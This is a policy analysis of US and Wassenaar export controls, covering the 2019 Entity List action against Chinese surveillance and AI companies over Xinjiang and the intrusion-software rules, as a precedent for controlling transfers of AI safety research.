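# Surveillance technology export controls as a precedent for restricting transfers of AI safety research

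## How export controls work and which research they leave alone

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may go to a foreign country or person. Many export controls cover dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or repressive ones. Since 2013, governments have used them to keep surveillance and hacking tools from states that use such tools for repression. This history is relevant to AI because some methods for making AI systems safe can also be used for censorship. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most dual-use exports.

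Suppose a US laboratory has trained a content classifier, a model that flags text in a category its developers chose, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A company in China asks for a copy so that its chatbot can refuse requests for such instructions. But the classifier could also flag posts about a banned religious movement if it were retrained on different examples. Whether the laboratory needs a licence depends on what it sends, who receives it, how the recipient will use it and, to a surprising degree, whether the laboratory plans to publish.

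### Controls by item, by end user and by end use

The most familiar way to frame a control is by item. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The licence requirement depends on the code and the destination. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added ECCN 4E091, an entry for AI model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the weights entry.

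An end-user control restricts exports based on who receives them. The best-known instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the US government reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, such restrictions may cover everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including items that are on no control list and would otherwise ship freely. They generally apply whether the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final recipient.

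End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for. An exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence, whatever the item is and wherever the weapons will be made. The November 2026 rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also added an end-use control, which requires a licence for advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. This control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

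Each type of control has gaps. An item control needs a technical definition, and a loose definition also restricts harmless products. A list of end users avoids that problem but doesn't cover anyone who is not on it, such as a listed company's new subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, but later suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place through 10 January 2027. End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows, and a developer whose software anyone can retrain may know little about how it will be used.

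### From classification to review policy

Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that an export review depends on the who, what, where and why of a transaction. The exporter must first establish whether the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies this term to nearly everything in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items. Foreign software is generally included when controlled US software makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. BIS has jurisdiction over any item subject to the EAR, and the exporter has to work through the remaining steps to determine whether a licence is needed.

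The exporter next classifies the item by looking for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes it. If there is none, as may be the case for the laboratory's classifier, the item is EAR99, the residual class, and can go to most destinations without a licence. A new kind of product may not stay EAR99, since BIS can put it under a temporary code while deciding whether it should have its own entry.

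The exporter then checks the destination against the item's code, screens the partner against the government's lists, and looks for signs that the stated purpose is false. If these checks show that a licence is required, a licence exception may still remove the need to apply. For example, *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), allows US universities to release technology and source code to their own full-time regular employees under certain conditions.

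If no exception fits, the laboratory applies for a licence, and BIS judges the application under a stated review policy. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open, while a presumption of denial means that the application will normally fail. A single listing can use both policies. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which listed 28 Chinese organisations over repression in Xinjiang, offered case-by-case review for a narrow group of items, including consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. Everything else faced a presumption of denial, with no licence exceptions. The laboratory would need a licence to send a classifier to one of those organisations, even if the classifier were EAR99, and would probably not get one.

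### Technology, release and deemed exports

Export law covers knowledge as well as objects. BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, formula, manual or conversation. Because the information must be necessary for some item, general knowledge of how neural networks learn does not count as technology merely because it is useful. Apart from the anti-boycott rules, the EAR do not cover information outside this definition.

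Technology is transferred through release, which occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. Lawyers call a release inside the United States a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS (2016) adopted the current definitions partly to bring them closer to the separate rules on arms.

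An export can occur without a file crossing a border. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* describes everyday ways a release can occur, such as a technical discussion, a training session, or a demonstration that reveals controlled technology. The university tells its staff that hiring a foreign researcher does not in itself create a deemed export, and that permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons. A release needs a licence if the information is controlled and the rules require one for the recipient's country.

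For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Giving a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in California the source code of a controlled program could therefore require a licence, while giving her the object code is not a deemed export. Emailing the object code to Shanghai, however, is an ordinary export.

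Export controls treat remote use differently. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically held that no export occurs when foreign users run software on a US server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the same approach in the 2016 rule, where BIS reasoned that potential access alone is not a release because it reveals nothing. Wiley reads the November 2026 rule as materially narrowing the allowance for remote computing without overturning it.

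### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions cover much of what researchers share. Information that qualifies for either one is not subject to the EAR, so there is no need to check whether it is on a control list or how it will be used.

One exclusion covers published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. This includes material available through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, conferences generally accessible to the interested public and open websites. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

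The exclusion for published information does not apply when circulation is restricted, as when a laboratory gives a file to a chosen partner on terms that forbid passing it on. Some encryption software also stays subject to the EAR after publication, as do publicly downloadable files that are ready for a machine tool to use in making a firearm's frame or receiver. These exceptions suggest that the exclusion is partly a regulatory choice. BIS says that the part of the regulations containing both exclusions sets out how far it has exercised its authority, not how far that authority goes. The Constitution may be a firmer limit, since Harvard Law Review interprets the published-information rule as an expression of First Amendment values.

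The other exclusion, in section 734.8, covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research here means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* traces the idea to National Security Decision Directive 189, a presidential policy from 1985. Research outside universities can also qualify. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, intent to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper.

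Researchers can lose this exclusion without noticing, often through a clause in a contract. The regulation and Berkeley Lab's guidance to its staff cover these situations:

| What happens | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| A sponsor reads the draft solely to check that it does not disclose the sponsor's own proprietary information | It holds |
| A review solely to protect patent rights delays publication temporarily | It holds |
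| A sponsor may decide which results appear | It lapses |
| The researchers sign a confidentiality agreement related to the research | It lapses |
| The team accepts limits on its members' citizenship | It lapses |
| The laboratory decides to keep results restricted or proprietary | It lapses from that decision |
| All restrictions on publication expire | It applies again |

The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. Controlled technology that a sponsor provides to start a project remains subject to the EAR, and Stony Brook University gives the same warning about controlled equipment and source code. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that software they do not release as open source is subject to export controls even when it results from their research. This reading is cautious but fits the text, because a program that nobody plans to release is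 not intended for publication.

BIS states that even joint research with an organisation on the Entity List cannot fall under the list's licence requirements if it is limited to fundamental research. The partners may need a licence once the work involves transferring an item that is subject to the EAR and does not meet the conditions of section 734.8.

### Catch-all controls and "is informed" letters

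An item that falls under neither exclusion and is not on any control list may still need a licence. Catch-all controls require one based on what the exporter knows, or has been told by the government, about the end use or end user. For example, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is intended, even in part, for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries.

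Under these rules, an exporter who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so ignoring the evidence doesn't help. Companies and universities must evaluate warning signs, or "red flags", and determine whether they have an innocent explanation. Sometimes BIS raises a red flag itself in a letter about a particular customer, which calls for more checking before the company fills the order.

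An "is informed" letter goes further and imposes a licence requirement on its recipient at once, without public rulemaking. Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024) explains that each letter specifies the items or activities it covers and the review policy for applications, and that proceeding without a licence violates the EAR. BIS has used these letters to act before a general rule was ready, as it did with chip companies in 2022, before that October's controls on exports to China. Acting this way can be unfair to recipients, because a competitor that receives no letter may keep selling. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) made roughly this complaint, pointing out that the items in the letters are on no control list and that companies are not treated equally. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same tool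 to restrict foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

These powers mostly apply only to items subject to the EAR, so they do not reach material that the regulations exclude. The exception is that US persons, including companies organised in the United States and anyone physically there, may need a licence to support certain activities even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. The activities BIS lists are nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work and some military-intelligence uses, but not domestic repression.

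### Human-rights grounds and national-security grounds

A human-rights-based control has the stated purpose of preventing repression or abuse. A national-security control is meant to counter threats to the country that imposes it, such as a rival's weapons programme. The same camera or chip can raise both concerns, but the stated purpose affects what officials have to show and which powers they can use.

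The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, includes protecting human rights in the foreign policy that export controls may carry out. In the Xinjiang listings, the abuses were the factual basis for a legal finding that the organisations had acted contrary to US foreign policy interests or had enabled others to do so. The committee that made the finding has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To list a party, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party is involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS applies this standard to both foreign policy and national security cases. The statute also lets BIS skip the usual public notice and comment.

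Officials who want to act against repression do not have to prove a military use, but they have fewer tools than they would in a national security case. The statute's power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which the Commerce Department cited in its letter to Anthropic, covers technology essential to national security, and the controls on US persons' support do not cover repression. The Entity List is the most natural tool for a case based on human rights alone. Such a case also depends heavily on the administration of the day, because the executive largely defines foreign policy interests.

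### What a laboratory can transfer

"AI safety research" covers quite different methods. Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or another model, rate as better. An output classifier checks what an AI system is about to show its user and blocks or flags material in specified categories. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find the requests that make it misbehave. A laboratory can pass on any of these methods in several forms, and the legal concepts above fit each form differently:

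- A paper or manual explains the method and leaves the partner to rebuild it. In export law this is information, so it counts as technology only if it is necessary for some item.
- Code lets the partner repeat the work directly. Source code can give rise to a deemed export inside the United States, and object code cannot.
- Labelled data consists of examples that people have sorted, for instance into permitted and forbidden. With enough of them the partner can train a classifier of its own.
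- Trained weights give the partner the finished classifier once it has the software to run them. Harvard Law Review considers access to a model's weights, as opposed to its answers, probably a release of technology.
- Hands-on help might be a training course, a visiting engineer or a joint debugging session. Here the release can take place entirely in conversation, and there may be no file for anyone to classify.

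## The 2019 US listing of Chinese AI companies over Xinjiang

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over repression in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim minorities live. According to *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, this was the first time the government had explicitly treated human rights as a foreign policy interest when listing anyone. Eight of the 28 were technology companies, two of which were funding AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

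### The organisations and the case against them

Twenty of the 28 listed entities are police bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, eighteen municipal and county bureaus, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are companies. Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop facial recognition, and iFlytek specialises in speech. Meiya Pico makes tools for extracting data from phones, and Yixin reportedly analysed data for the authorities. Fortune (2019) put SenseTime's value at $7.5 billion, which made it the world's most valuable AI start-up, with Megvii at $4 billion and Yitu at $2.4 billion.

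BIS found that the police bodies were engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were enabling those activities. Its only stated factual ground for both findings was that the organisations "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, arbitrary detention and surveillance. The committee that makes these decisions needs specific facts about each party, but BIS did not publish them, so readers of the rule cannot learn, for example, what Yitu sold or to which bureau.

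CSIS collected some details that journalists had already reported. iFlytek had supplied voiceprint technology to police bureaus in Xinjiang, allegedly for biometric databases. SenseTime had allegedly provided software for smart glasses that let an officer photograph a face in a crowd and get back a name and address. Police used an app linked to Meiya Pico to copy messages, photographs and location data from phones during street checks. Hikvision and Dahua had reportedly built facial recognition meant to identify ethnic minorities, though they began to phase it out in 2018.

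The Chinese government denies repressing these minorities and has said that the camps in Xinjiang are for re-education (The Washington Times, 2020). CSIS describes them as extrajudicial detention facilities that had held more than a million people since 2017. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Chinese companies added to Entity List for Uighur abuse role* (2019), SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" by the decision, obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of ethics for AI. It had also told the New York Times that it knew of no use of its technology to profile Uyghurs. iFlytek was less categorical a few months before the listing, when it declined to discuss its business with security agencies in Xinjiang but told Reuters that "some of the cooperation and content relates to security matters" (*Risky partner*).

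### What needs a licence, and the exception for safety equipment

Anyone sending one of the 28 organisations an item subject to the EAR needs a licence. CSIS notes that US companies typically cannot even supply software updates. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that some listings cover only items on the Commerce Control List, whereas the Xinjiang listing also covers EAR99 items, which include most ordinary commercial software. BIS justified the requirement by saying that reviewing exports in advance would let it stop US items from being used in the abuses.

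BIS reviews items under eight control numbers and a group of EAR99 consumer and medical products case by case, as exceptions to the presumption of denial. BIS listed the numbers without describing them, but eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* gives their content, and Base's *ECCN 2A983*, a private copy of the official entry, covers explosives detectors. The last two numbers are the software and technology counterparts of 2A983, since the letters D and E mark those categories throughout the list.

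| Control number | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1A004.c | Systems that detect biological agents, radioactive materials or chemical weapons |
| 1A004.d | Electronic equipment that automatically detects traces of explosives |
| 1A995 | Civilian protective and detection equipment, such as personal radiation dosimeters |
| 1A999.a | Other equipment for detecting and measuring radiation |
| 1D003 | Software that enables equipment to work as a 1A004.c detector |
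| 2A983 | Automated detectors of explosives or detonators |
| 2D983 and 2E983 | Software and technology for 2A983 detectors |

The EAR99 products are things like surgical masks, examination gloves and disinfectant soap.

The first human-rights listing treated safety goods more leniently than other goods. This leniency covered hardware, software and know-how, and it applied to all 28 organisations. A police bureau in Xinjiang could in principle receive an American explosives detector, which would be useful for protecting a railway station and for running a checkpoint.

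Even under the exception, an exporter needs a licence, which BIS may refuse. BIS left out the neighbouring entries 1A004.a and 1A004.b, which cover gas masks and protective suits. Some of those masks protect against tear gas, so they would help officers who were using it on a crowd. BIS did not explain its choices, but the omission is consistent with BIS having considered how police might use each kind of equipment, and not only whether it is protective.

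All the goods on the list guard against physical dangers. The owner of a nerve-agent detector, for example, can't retrain it to find banned religious writing. None of the goods is comparable to software that screens text or images, so the 2019 rule supports the idea of an exception for safety goods but doesn't show that BIS would extend one to AI.

BIS has repeated and widened the exception in later listings. In July 2020, it listed eleven more organisations over Xinjiang and, citing the pandemic, added case-by-case review for anything needed to detect, identify or treat infectious disease (BIS, 2020). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on Five Chinese Entities* records the same terms for another group. The disease provision was still in use in March 2023. BIS can therefore add a new category of safety goods quickly, without amending the control list.

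### What the listing left alone

The listing requires a licence only for items going to the companies, so Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019) overstated it by describing it as a ban on commercial relationships with them. BIS confirms that a listing does not prohibit purchases from a listed party, though it advises buyers to check whether any US-origin goods on offer reached the seller lawfully. BIS's *Huawei Entity Listing FAQs* (2020) explain that, under Huawei's separate listing, Americans may import its phones but need a licence to send one back for repair. The licence requirement also does not stop a university from accepting a listed company's money or holding its shares. Bloomberg's data showed that MIT was an investor in Megvii.

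The exclusions for published information and fundamental research also allowed engineers at SenseTime to keep reading American papers and writing papers with American researchers. Much open research with China's surveillance sector did continue. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarises an investigation of two Chinese state laboratories that had co-authored about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. One of them, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, has partnerships with China's Ministry of Public Security, iFlytek and SenseTime. The foundation regards this collaboration as a loophole that lets publicly funded knowledge reach an apparatus of repression. Its evidence of the partnerships is stronger than its evidence of harm. The papers vary widely and include work on medical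 imaging, which the investigators count because its methods "can be extended" to identifying people. Co-authorship alone does not show that the police gained anything they could not have read in the published papers.

Some institutions went further than the law requires. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of restricted parties. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the database included Megvii and dozens of other Chinese organisations, and the handbook implied that the conference would reject papers from all of them. The China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists, stopped funding attendance at the conference. It complained that NeurIPS was bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body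 Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

The organisers reversed the policy after four days. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and admitted that the database covered far more than the restrictions it had to follow. Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference's ban applies only to people and organisations on a separate Treasury sanctions list, often used against militants and drug traffickers. In April, CAST was still refusing to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work, and some Chinese researchers had decided not to submit any.

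### How universities responded

MIT had the most visible ties to the listed companies. SenseTime was the first company to join its Intelligence Quest, a research programme on human and machine intelligence. In August 2018 the university announced 27 projects that the partnership would fund, in fields such as linguistics and biology. Two days after the government announced the listing, Bloomberg reported that MIT would review its relationships with all the listed organisations and "modify any interactions, as necessary".

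iFlytek's agreement dated from June 2018. MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek* announced joint work with the university's main computer science laboratory, and the company helped to pay for three projects, on health care, speech recognition and more human-like AI. MIT ended the agreement in February 2020, less than two years in. The Washington Times, citing Wired, attributed the decision to a review under tighter guidelines for accepting money from companies in China, and noted that some students and staff had opposed the relationship. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said that the university took concerns about both security and human rights seriously.

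The listing probably reinforced a process already under way at MIT, which had begun to tighten its rules earlier in 2019, when it cut ties with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Officials could also cite the listing. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, travelled to Boston in November 2019 to warn against business with the listed companies. When MIT's decision became public, he praised it and urged other institutions to "cut ties" with companies listed for violating human rights, which was more than the rule required.

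Other institutions adopted review procedures instead of cutting ties. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* calls for a review of visits, guest lectures and postdoctoral posts that a listed organisation pays for. Reviewers check whether the person would have access to technology subject to the EAR, or would join a project that does not qualify as fundamental research. Kansas State University requires staff to seek approval for any research collaboration with a listed organisation, preferably four weeks ahead, and warns that even an unintentional violation could cost the university federal funding.

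These precautions seem large relative to the number of known violations. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reported that in ten years BIS had received at least nine disclosures from universities about possibly illegal exports to listed organisations, involving items such as genetic material and hafnium, a metal used in nuclear reactors. Universities report these cases themselves, so the true number may be higher. BIS found that the errors often began with confusion about what the Entity List restricts. Such confusion can just as easily lead a university to refuse legal work. According to MIT's *University Engagement with China* (2022), the lack of clear and consistent federal guidance on China "has harmed the U.S. scientific enterprise".

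Researchers describe the same caution. Ren Mengye of New York University, NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real" and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration between the two countries on AI peaked in 2019. The listing came that year, but its share of the decline is unknown. American scientists also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a federal programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

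### Later listings on human-rights grounds

The 2019 decision became a model for later listings. After eleven additions in July 2020, BIS (2021) listed another group, including Leon Technology and several other technology companies from Xinjiang. In March 2023 BIS (2023) added organisations that collect and analyse genetic data. This time it also cited a significant risk that their work would be diverted to China's military programmes, so the listing combined a concern about surveillance with a conventional security concern.

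Until 2023, BIS relied on the general phrase "foreign policy interests" and had to explain each time that these included human rights. An amendment that year expressly named the protection of human rights as one of those interests. BIS had already been listing organisations on this ground for more than three years, so the amendment created no new power, but it made the practice harder to challenge as an improvised reading of the rules.

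The US has justified its recent measures against Chinese AI on different grounds. BIS (2026) presented its November rule on remote access to advanced chips as a way to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. A listed company that could not buy chips might have rented computing power abroad instead, and the rule closes that route. But the rule applies based on where a customer has its headquarters, whether or not the customer helped the Xinjiang police.

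### What the listing achieved

CSIS expected the listing to hurt some of the companies, at least in the short term, because they depended on American processors. The evidence since then is mixed and limited. iFlytek's revenue rose by 27 per cent in 2019, though the listing affected only the last three months of that year. In the first quarter of 2020, revenue fell by 28 per cent from a year earlier, and the company lost about 131 million yuan (US$18 million). Nspirement, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government, reported these figures and suggested that US sanctions were partly responsible for the poor quarter. iFlytek blamed the pandemic, and one quarter's results are not enough to show whether the listing hurt the company.

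SenseTime's case is better documented. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2021), the company told potential investors in August 2021 that the listing "has not had any material adverse impact" on its business. It was selling shares and so had a motive to sound confident, but it also gave a legal reason. In 2020 BIS had narrowed the entry from SenseTime in general to one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime. A listing covers only the company it names, so SenseTime's lawyers concluded that the parent and its other subsidiaries could trade freely with US firms.

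It is unclear how much of SenseTime's business the listing still affects. Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents the company considered material, but the copyright notice on SenseTime's main website changed from naming Beijing SenseTime in July 2021 to naming Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day the company filed its prospectus. The Commerce Department told Axios only that the entry reflected the information available to the committee. The committee must be unanimous to modify an entry, so all its members must have accepted the narrower wording, whatever their reasons.

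Intermediaries are another weak point. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that since 2022 at least 23 Chinese companies that the chip designer Nvidia names as partners had won contracts to supply organisations listed for military ties. The records do not show that every contract included Nvidia products, but some tenders specified Nvidia chips, which suggests that listed buyers expected local sellers to have them. Buyers in Xinjiang could use the same kind of supplier.

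The policy was meant to reduce surveillance of people in Xinjiang, but company accounts and procurement records do not show whether surveillance has fallen. The known change in product design, Hikvision and Dahua's retreat from identifying ethnic minorities, began before the listing. In July 2021, BIS was still adding technology suppliers in Xinjiang to the list, and the Human Rights Foundation's findings suggest that SenseTime and iFlytek still had research partners close to the police in 2025. Chinese suppliers could already provide much of what the police needed, so cutting off American parts was unlikely to end the surveillance.

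Supporters of the listing can argue that the government also meant it to stop American companies from contributing to the abuses and to record its condemnation of them. The listing did better by that standard, since exporters now need permission, which the government will usually refuse. But the clearest documented effects are on universities and a conference, which changed their behaviour well beyond what the rule required, while SenseTime reported almost no effect.

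### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

In 2025, BIS tried to close the gap for subsidiaries with the Affiliates Rule, which covered companies at least half owned by listed parties. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the rule also covered a listed organisation's foreign branches and offices. A significant minority stake, or a tie such as shared board members, did not trigger the licence requirement but counted as a red flag that called for further checks.

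The rule would have done little about SenseTime. It extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, and the listed company, Beijing SenseTime, is itself a subsidiary. Its parent would have stayed outside the licence requirement, as would sister companies in which Beijing SenseTime held no large stake, although the shared ownership would have been a red flag. Hikvision and Megvii, which BIS listed directly, would have found it harder to trade through companies they own.

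The question has no practical effect for now because the rule remains suspended. BIS gave no reason for the latest extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked it to the two countries' trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that Beijing would also suspend its ban on dual-use exports to the 16 entities for another two months from 10 November, under an understanding reached in trade talks. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported the same extension for companies on China's "unreliable entity list".

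The Xinjiang listings remain in force, but how far they extend to a listed company's subsidiaries now depends on trade negotiations that are not about the treatment of Uyghurs.

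## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Xinjiang listing restricted exports to named organisations. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, tried instead to define surveillance tools by what they do. Its definition of hacking software covered much everyday computer security work, and the members took four years to agree on exemptions for that work.

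### The arrangement and the Arab Spring

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of seventeen states that kept weapons from the Soviet bloc and China. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use items, and each member controls the listed items under its own law. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) counted 41 members, and India joined in 2017. The members include Russia but not China or Israel, although Israeli law adopts the lists automatically.

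The members change the lists by consensus at a meeting each December, so any member can block a change. But no member can stop another's exports. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, identify this as a basic difference from COCOM, whose members had formal reviews and vetoes.

Britain and France proposed the new controls after the Arab Spring. When governments fell in 2011, their archives showed that Western companies had supplied them with censorship and surveillance technology. The Guardian reported that a British firm had offered spying software to the Egyptian government, and in 2012 France opened a judicial inquiry into Amesys, a French company, over alleged sales of surveillance systems to Libya. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that campaigners had also pressed the British government to use its existing powers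 against exports of intrusion tools. Wassenaar's controls on devices that intercept calls by impersonating mobile phone masts, which the United States adopted in 2012, were a recent precedent.

The December 2013 meeting added two kinds of product to the dual-use list: products related to intrusion software and equipment for monitoring the internet traffic of whole populations. The monitoring entry covers only products that perform every function it lists. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that a product must tap a national or large regional network, extract data, search it for personal information and map the relationships between users. The entry excludes firewalls and systems that can handle only a campus network. When BIS later asked for public comments, this entry attracted far fewer than the one on intrusion software.

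### What the 2013 text defined and what it controlled

The definition of intrusion software has two parts, and a program must satisfy both. First, someone must have specially designed or modified it to escape detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. Second, it must do at least one of these things:

- extract data from the device, or change system or user data
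- alter the normal path by which a program runs, so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, software that protects copyright, and software that owners install to track or recover their devices.

After defining intrusion software, the members chose to control the equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it, rather than the intrusion software itself. In practice, the controls covered the console from which a police force creates and directs such programs, but not the program an intruder leaves on a victim's phone.

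The controls apparently left out samples of malicious software to protect security researchers, who constantly exchange them. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, shared that concern but thought the drafting failed to address it. Researchers also exchange the tools and methods that produce the samples, and the text controlled those. Software firms find flaws in their own products partly by generating test attacks automatically, so a control on generating intrusion software would also cover this defensive work.

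Bratus and colleagues also argued that the definition itself was far too broad because many ordinary products alter how other programs run, such as a Microsoft library used to patch and monitor software and an early personal firewall for Windows. This argument is weaker than their point about tools and methods, which does not depend on it. It relies on the second half of the definition, but the first half requires software to evade detection or defeat a device's protections, and a firewall does not obviously do either.

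### One email under three texts

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in a program made by a German company. The researcher writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious. The researcher emails the exploit to the company so that it can repair the program, and neither side plans to publish the details. How the rules treat the email depends on what it contains.

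| Part of the email | 2013 Wassenaar text | 2015 US proposal | 2017 Wassenaar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit code | Not controlled | No licence | Not controlled |
| A description of the flaw and its cause | Unclear | No licence, according to BIS's guidance | Not controlled |
| Notes on developing a reliable exploit | Controlled | Licence needed | Exempt, because the company will repair the flaw |
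| A program specially designed to generate such exploits | Controlled | Licence needed | Still controlled |

Under the 2013 text, the notes count as technology for developing intrusion software, and Wassenaar's general exemptions for public information and basic research do not cover them if they remain private. The 2015 proposal did not exempt private notes either. *Wassenaar Arrangement FAQ published*, a discussion on the security company Bugcrowd's forum, covers guidance in which BIS said that technical data sent to a software maker would be outside the EAR if both sides understood that it would become public. A researcher who agreed to keep the details private would have needed a licence to send them to any country except Canada.

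Under the 2017 text, whether the researcher needs authorisation no longer depends on publication. In its 2022 guidance, BIS considers almost the same case and concludes that the researcher needs no authorisation for the flaw, the exploit code or the accompanying information. The program that generates the exploit code remains on the control list, but a US licence exception created in 2021 would normally let the researcher send it to a private German company.

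The exemption removes only the licence requirement that comes from the control list. BIS warns that the Entity List can still impose one, and says that exempted notes would probably be EAR99. The Xinjiang listing covers EAR99 items, so an American who sent Hikvision private notes on a flaw in its cameras would appear to need a licence, even though the repair would protect everyone who owns the cameras. Arranging to publish the notes would avoid the requirement, but it would also give attackers the details, possibly before owners had installed the repair.

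### The 2015 proposal

On 20 May 2015, BIS published its plan for putting the 2013 controls into US law. The plan was stricter than Wassenaar required. It would have allowed almost no licence exceptions, apart from some for exports to or for the US government, and would have removed the usual exception for mass-market software. BIS stated that the controls would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. The controls would also cover proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

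BIS would have treated applications favourably if the recipient was, for example, a US subsidiary outside certain countries or a government agency in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. It would have judged most others case by case, partly on whether the export was consistent with promoting human rights. It proposed a presumption of denial for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS defined neither term. An exploit that a researcher is about to report is usually a zero-day exploit, so the presumption of denial would have applied to the material that software makers most need to see.

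BIS chose to consult the public on the rule, which the law did not require, because it did not know what the effects would be. It asked companies how many extra licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate research. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that Wassenaar's members had adopted the underlying text without much public debate, so for many researchers the consultation was the first real chance to object.

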